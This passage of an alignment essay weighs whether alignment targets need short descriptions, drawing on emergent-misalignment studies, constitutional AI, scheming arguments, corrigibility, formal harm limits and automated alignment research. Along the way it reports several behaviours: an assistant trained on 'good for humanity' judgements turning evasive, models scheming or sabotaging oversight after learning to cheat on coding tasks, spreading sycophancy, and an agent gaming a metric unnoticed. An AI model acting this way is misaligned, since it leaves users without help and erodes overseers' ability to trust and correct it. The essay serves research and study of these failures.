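Other evidence supports this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and their collaborators found that a general solution, in which a model becomes misaligned on all topics, was much easier to achieve than a narrow one confined to the training topic. They judged this by efficiency (roughly, how much a given change to the model improves the fit) and stability (how well the solution survives disturbance). Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules found one, since no run both fitted the financial data as well as the others and behaved clearly better on other topics. They varied only the schedule, though, and a method that explicitly penalised changes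 on other topics might do better.

The broad solution also takes only a small change to the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with the simplest kind of adjustment to nine layers of a model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that different harmful datasets push a model's weights in similar directions.

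Nadaf's experiment comes closest to showing that the bad character was in the model before any harmful training. Using the model as it was before that training, he gave it the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who seemed to be speaking. For each of four unrelated topics, he kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The topics' directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Blocking the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

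Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. We would expect this if the model had learned the narrow habit by way of the broad character, but it means Nadaf hasn't found a way to get one without the other. All of these results come from a single model.

There are rival explanations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training moves the model towards a worse character and also damages its ability to keep different characters apart. Some of the effect may just be forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, the most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, which a simple shift towards a villainous character doesn't explain.

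### How far does a lesson spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely bad behaviour on the training topic tracks bad behaviour on other topics. They fine-tuned five models under many settings and converted each rate of bad behaviour to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The converted rates for the training topic and for another topic fell close to a straight line, and different models mostly shared the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights moved a model along the line without making the line much flatter, so bad behaviour on other topics fell mainly when the model also learned less of it on the training topic.

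Restricting training to the last three layers flattened the line. For medical training and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose that unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84% and that unsafe do-it-yourself advice starts at 16%. Unsafe do-it-yourself advice would then rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the flatter one. So designers have some control over breadth, which the 21-bit calculation leaves out.

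Sycophancy spread furthest across topics. A model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about money, security and sport at almost the same rate, regardless of which layers had changed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that honesty is the easy thing to learn, because sycophancy is one of the traits most opposed to it.

A broad good character might be just as easy to pick up. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign examples were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code, even when the examples were on a different subject. This is encouraging, but the model was returning to a character that much longer training had already given it. The result doesn't show that 200 examples could create that character, or that the character would hold up in situations that no training covered.

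### One principle or twenty

We can also test what a model already knows by giving it a short written description of a target and seeing what it does. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses such descriptions in training. One model compares pairs of answers according to a written principle, a second learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions become the reward for training an assistant.

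In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of principles. One set had four principles for each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The other had nine wordings of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In the cleanest comparison, both sets were used to judge the same questions and answers.

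The model trained on the general idea did nearly as well on several traits and somewhat worse overall. It was weakest on insistence on a personal identity, where it picked the harmless answer a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes sense, since an AI's sense of self has no obvious connection to the good of humanity. The model also beat a system trained on human feedback at recognising ordinary harmful answers, which the principles never described.

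On the worrying traits, the general principle seemed to work only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse. The text was equally short for both, so the difference came from the models. "Good for humanity" is a short description only for a model that has already learned a lot about what is good for humanity.

The description behind this result is also longer than it looks. The nine wordings come to about 160 words, or 1,600 bits at ten bits a word. When Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant only on judgements based on these wordings, it became evasive after about 250 steps, telling people to consult human experts. Such non-answers scored well on "good for humanity", which turned out to be a proxy for the intended target. Kundu and colleagues fixed this by adding 97,706 human judgements about which answers were more helpful.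 At up to one bit each, these could contain about 60 times as much information as the wordings.

Kundu and colleagues themselves see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the interpretation to the model, because that interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such biases may be hard to notice before people start using the system. Specific principles also gave better control over particular harms.

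### Compressing what people prefer

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran the process backwards. They started with people's choices between pairs of answers and looked for a few written principles that would let a language model reproduce them:

maximise agreement(original choices, choices the model makes given c), with at most n principles in c

A language model proposes principles that might explain individual choices. The method then merges near-duplicates, tests the rest and keeps those that help most.

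GPT-4o needs almost no extra description to match ordinary human preferences, but unusual ones have to be spelled out. On a standard set of human choices, it did about as well with no principles as with a list of them. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with a list. A shorter instruction, "pick whichever answer you think is worse", should give about 73%.

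The principles can also describe preferences that people wouldn't endorse. In two large collections of choices, "select the response that is overly lengthy" matched people's choices about 57% of the time. Any short summary of what people choose will include some of their bad habits.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested lists of up to 30 principles with six sets of language models on three collections of choices between two answers. On average, a model with the list predicted 64.5% of new choices correctly. If both answers are equally likely to win, each choice contains one bit of information, and a prediction with that accuracy supplies only 0.06 bits. Recording a million choices would still take about 940,000 bits. A short constitution clearly misses most of the information in the data, although some of what it misses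 must be noise, because people disagree with each other and with themselves.

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because it doesn't settle what to do when the principles conflict. With the principles held fixed, they found that a language model's overall judgement matched a simple majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised this to 78%. Different models applying the same principle also agreed on 73% of votes, compared with 81% for repeated runs of one model. So the same text specifies a somewhat different target for each model, and the length of a constitution means little unless we also specify which model will interpret it.

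*C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's earlier principles to 15 for training, four of them about cultural sensitivity. Anthropic itself has instead lengthened its constitution. The 2026 version has sixty-odd pages, or about 240,000 bits at 400 words a page and ten bits a word, which is 150 times as many as in the nine wordings about humanity. One reason for the length is that prose can explain how to weigh principles against each other and why, while a list leaves that to the reader. The constitution is still less than a twentieth of the 5 million bits estimated earlier for human values with interacting concepts, and it relies on the model for the meaning of words like "good".

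### Knowing what is good

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models' grasp of human values weakens the case for pessimism based on the complexity of those values. If people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer, they no longer have to write human values down. Kundu and colleagues' results support this, because training on a five-word principle had much of the effect of training on a long list of principles.

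The usual reply is that knowing a value isn't the same as having it. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well. Defenders of the complexity thesis add that they always expected a highly intelligent system to understand people and were worried about what it would want. Emergent misalignment illustrates the difference. When a model recommends crimes after training on insecure code, then behaves well again after 200 benign examples, its knowledge of what crime is has probably stayed much the same throughout.

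In constitutional AI, designers use a model's knowledge of what is good to supply the reward, which they can do even if having that knowledge doesn't make the model good. Barnett therefore seems right that, at least for everyday cases, the length of a description of human values is now a poor reason to think they can't be specified. The careful form of the complexity thesis survives because it always exempted pointers such as "what this model would call good". But this pointer is fragile. The training that produced the evasive assistant exposed a weakness in it within a few hundred steps, and the designers noticed only because the failure was harmless and obvious.

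### Does simplicity favour schemers?

A schemer, in the sense Joe Carlsmith discussed in 2023, is a model that behaves well in training to get power later. One argument for expecting schemers appeals to simplicity. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training could settle on the simplest such goal. Suppose that goal takes one concept, or 17 bits, to describe, and the goal the designers intended takes five, or 85 bits. Both lead to perfect behaviour in training, so a simplicity prior would favour the schemer by a factor of 2^68.

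In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised arguments for scheming, including the claim that schemers are likely because so many possible goals would produce them. They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions memorise the training data than capture the real pattern. Mingard and colleagues' experiment supports their point. Nearly all of the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit half the column get the other half wrong, but networks still tend to find one that generalises when the pattern is simple.

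This is a strong objection to counting goals, but the argument from simplicity doesn't count them. It relies on the same bias that keeps networks from memorising. A more relevant objection, which Belrose and Pope also make, is that a network may not contain a separate goal that could get shorter while everything else stays the same. The measured bias applies to whole functions from inputs to outputs. A schemer's function has to include everything an honest model does in training, what the schemer does when it stops pretending, and a way of telling when to stop, so its description looks longer than the honest model's.

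Carlsmith's side can answer that a capable planner could work out how to please its trainers from its one-concept goal, so nobody needs to write the good behaviour into it separately. If the model has to be a good planner anyway, this takes no extra bits, though it does take extra thinking on every question. The 2^68 therefore depends on the assumption that the model is internally a general planner with a short goal attached. If it is more like a bundle of habits and characters learned from human text, we learn very little from comparing the lengths of goals.

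So far, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning brings out a recognisable type of person more readily than a bare goal. Some of Wang and colleagues' models wrote in their reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona, which a careful schemer would be unlikely to do. But the researchers had trained these models directly to give bad answers. When they looked at models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, a setting closer to how developers train agents, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broadly villainous behaviour.

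## How much should simplicity count when choosing what to research?

If a target has a short description, designers have less to convey and can check it more easily. Wentworth argues that if corrigibility turns out to be mathematically simple, researchers who look for it inside a model can tell more easily whether they have found the right concept. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens suggests that designers with very different values might still agree on a short target.

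But a short description doesn't make a target easy to reach by training. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility has a short core, yet he still expects training to miss it. A near miss can also be disastrous, even if the only error is one wrong sign in a short formula. And a short target may not be useful. "Do nothing" is about as short as a target can be, and Wentworth doubts that a low-impact system could do much of interest.

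As a hypothetical example, if researchers have a 40% chance of finding a robust definition of some target and, once they have it, a 10% chance of getting a system to pursue it, their overall chance of success is 4%. Choosing a target so simple that they were certain to define it would raise this to 10%, while solving the training problem instead would raise it to 40%. Simplicity can remove only the part of the difficulty that comes from specification.

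### Where each bet needs brevity

Researchers are betting on several approaches, which need different things to be short:

| Research bet | What has to be short | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact definition (a "true name") | The definition, in mathematical terms | Developers can make a system pursue it |
| Find a concept inside a model and redirect the model's search towards it | The pointer, given the model's concepts | The model plans by a general search that researchers can redirect |
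| Aim only at corrigibility | The idea of keeping the principal in charge, for a learner with examples | Training adds no other goal, and the principal means well |
| Put formal limits on harm | The limits, given a model of the world | The world model is accurate, and the limits still allow useful work |
| Train motives that are good enough | Nothing | The motives work in the dangerous situations a system actually meets |

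Harms, who proposed aiming only at corrigibility, wants the target to be short so that nothing in it can conflict with accepting correction. He told Wilbin that current training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, and that any wider preferences would become distorted as a system improved itself. He would reward a model for giving up power and leave out moral values. But he calls this plan "extremely dangerous" and would rather slow AI development. Leaving out values shortens the target, but the principal then has to supply them.

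### Redirecting a model's search

Under Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a short pointer to the target would also solve part of the training problem. Researchers would find a model's internal concept for the target and the process the model uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to aim at the concept. This would set the goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values". He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

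Readers doubted that capable models contain a search that anyone could redirect. A model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of its skill would lie in coming up with good plans, and that skill might suit only its original goal. Another reader said that if you wanted Stockfish, a chess program, to have as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its tables of endgame positions would be useless.

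Wentworth answered that a planner can invent new shortcuts by temporarily ignoring constraints. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance, which helps with any destination. People also take on new goals all the time. Wentworth describes a job in which someone had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. These examples make some redirection plausible, but a redirected system might pursue its new goal much less well than its old one.

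The method also needs very good interpretability tools. One reader pointed out that weaker tools can help with other methods, for example by detecting when a model's computation involves pathogens, but are no use for redirecting a model's search. Even when researchers can detect a concept, as they can with truth in some models, they may not be able to use it to steer the model.

### Limits on harm

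David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, hopes to formalise something much smaller than human values. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad calls this hope the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). The hypothesis is that people can write down a set of features of possible futures, each with a score of zero or less, such that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely as long as every score stays near zero. The hypothesis also requires that keeping the scores near zero be feasible.

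davidad compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. If L is the loudness, the feature could be

min(0, 80 − L)

which is 0 for any quiet sound and −15 at 95 decibels. A theory of good music might fill a library, but this limit takes one line.

*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* describes what was at one time davidad's best hope for AI, a rule that an AI system must respect the boundary between each person and their surroundings. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, such a rule could protect people from violence and pandemics, but it probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because the cancer is already inside the boundary. The same discussion raises doubts about whether any finite set of rules would be enough. If none is, that would be a more serious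 problem for a permanent solution than for davidad's, which only has to prevent catastrophe for some decades while people work out the rest.

Even these limits might have long descriptions. davidad concedes that people are bad at evaluating formal statements of a few hundred lines, but hopes that natural abstractions will make the best statements "shockingly compact". He adds that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. So people can review a long text, but a reviewer of ordinary code can fix a mistake after it causes trouble.

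The limits also rely on a formal world model that people understand. The rule about loudness is short because physicists have already defined the decibel. A rule about boundaries needs a model that represents where people are and what would harm them, and that model could be enormous even if the rule takes only a few lines. davidad expects AI to write much of the model.

The programme that davidad founded at ARIA, a British research agency, has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that general AI systems were improving faster than expected, so the programme would build tools for them instead of training specialised ones. A formally verified firewall was the leading idea for a first demonstration. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematical safety checks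 has become less likely. A verified firewall would be valuable, but we would learn little from it about deontic sufficiency, because its specification doesn't have to define harm to people.

### Motives that are good enough

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a safe system may not need a target with a short description. Suppose training gives a model a concern for "schmonesty", a strange concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in other cases. If the model tried to fill the future with as much schmonesty as possible, even a small difference from honesty could be disastrous. Carlsmith instead wants the model to check each action it considers and reject the dishonest ones.

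Carlsmith compares this with the difference between recognising a cat and producing the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with an odd concept of a cat can still label most new photographs correctly. Similarly, two people can disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases and both be trustworthy in ordinary ones. Even a model that always picked the most "schmonest" action, meaning the most honest by a slightly wrong concept of honesty, would have no automatic reason to seek power, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal provides one. Carlsmith notes that people have argued that value is fragile, but nobody has made a similar case that slightly wrong corrigibility leads to catastrophe.

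The main difficulty is that people will also ask such a model to pursue long-term goals, like making money over ten years. The filter then has to reject every harmful plan the model considers in its search for profitable ones. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000. If the model considers 100 harmful plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that one gets through. If it considers a million harmful plans, about ten will get through. Carlsmith discusses this problem as "nearest unblocked neighbor", and points out that it would also affect a model with a perfectly human concept of honesty.

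For this reason he also relies on restricting what a system can do, and he is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on alien motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes the intermediate systems will help researchers find something better. This seems a good reason to give simplicity less weight for systems that mostly filter their actions, but not for systems that search as hard as they can for the best outcome.

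### What three failures show

Attempts to define targets exactly have mostly failed so far. How discouraging this is depends on how likely they were to succeed. Let p be the initial probability that a target has a short, robust definition, and let q be the chance that one serious effort would find the definition if it exists. After n independent failures, the probability that it exists is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [ p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p ]

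Suppose the odds are even at the start and q is 20%. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the definition exists, and are certain if it doesn't. The probability that it exists therefore falls from 50% to 0.512/1.512, or 34%. Other values of q give very different answers:

| Chance that one effort finds it | Probability it exists after 3 failures | After 10 failures | Chance that a fourth effort succeeds |
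|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 37% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

The last column matters most for deciding what to fund. Anyone who thinks that three failures prove little must also think that each effort, including the next one, had little chance of success. If a success is worth 20 times the cost of an effort and q is 20%, a fifth effort is worth funding after four failures, but a sixth is not worth funding after five.

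The formula also assumes that the failures are independent, but most early work on corrigibility looked for the same kind of answer, a utility function. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this shared assumption rules out success, and that each effort otherwise has a 40% chance of succeeding, so each effort's overall chance is still 20%. The probability is then 38% after three failures, and 33% instead of 10% after ten. After a few failures, an effort that drops the shared assumption is therefore worth much more than another that keeps it.

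### Probability, computation and knowledge

The initial 50% affects the result more than the three failures do. With q = 20%, three failures would lower a p of 80% to 67% and a p of 10% to 5%. One could choose p by looking at how often people have managed to formalise other concepts.

Probability and computation are encouraging cases. Mathematicians had been calculating with probabilities for nearly three centuries when Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, so a few decades without a definition of corrigibility isn't much evidence that none exists. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and others defined computation in several very different ways that all turned out to cover the same functions. Proposed definitions of corrigibility haven't converged like this. A shutdown rule, a measure of the principal's power and a ranked list of five values require different behaviour.

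Knowledge is a discouraging case. Many philosophers accepted that it is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. For instance, someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, but none has won general agreement.

Targets such as honesty and corrigibility seem more like the concept of knowledge, because people judge proposed definitions by their intuitions about cases. Mathematicians could also leave out the parts of an everyday idea that didn't fit their definition. Kolmogorov's axioms, for example, don't determine how likely rain is tomorrow. Alignment researchers can't safely leave manipulation out of a definition of corrigibility. It therefore seems reasonable to start with a probability below 50% that corrigibility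 has a short, complete definition, and a higher probability that a narrow part of it does, such as accepting shutdown.

### When AI does the research

AI can now do some alignment research cheaply, which changes how many attempts can be made and which kinds are worth making. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tested each one on a small model for about half an hour, and built on one another's results. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers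 mitigate alignment failures*.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released version's 72%.

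This mainly helps people who bet on good-enough motives, because they need many measured corrections, not a definition. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach from the existing literature. If agents that look for definitions also converge, we could learn little more from a thousand failed attempts than from ten.

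AI has also made proofs easy to produce. davidad points out that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. However, the checker only confirms that a theorem follows from a definition. A valid proof about Harms's flawed formula would not have protected against the flaw. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

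*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a related kind of judgement. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. Baig and colleagues used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. The best model, Fable 5, picked the favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the models' accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so both people and models might do better with more time.

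Choosing between proposals isn't the same as judging a definition, but an example with definitions shows how even an accurate judge can accept mostly wrong candidates when few are right. Suppose agents propose 1,000 definitions of corrigibility and exactly one is right. A judge who is correct about each definition 60% of the time would accept about 400 wrong ones. A judge who is correct 99% of the time would still accept about ten wrong ones, so a definition that passed would have only a 9% chance of being right.

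Rejecting a definition is easier than confirming one. An agent can search thousands of small cases for one where a definition recommends something terrible, and a person can usually recognise a terrible outcome. This makes failures quicker to find and more informative, so AI could help researchers give up on bad definitions sooner even if it rarely finds a good one. Empirical work could also improve how people judge alignment research, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test evaluation methods. People would have to watch those experiments closely. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a well-informed researcher who missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

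Simplicity should count for more in the parts of an alignment target that people themselves have to audit, such as a definition or a limit on harm. People can examine a 20-line definition written by AI agents far more thoroughly than a 2,000-line one. Simplicity should count for less in what a model learns from examples, because developers can measure the results and correct them.
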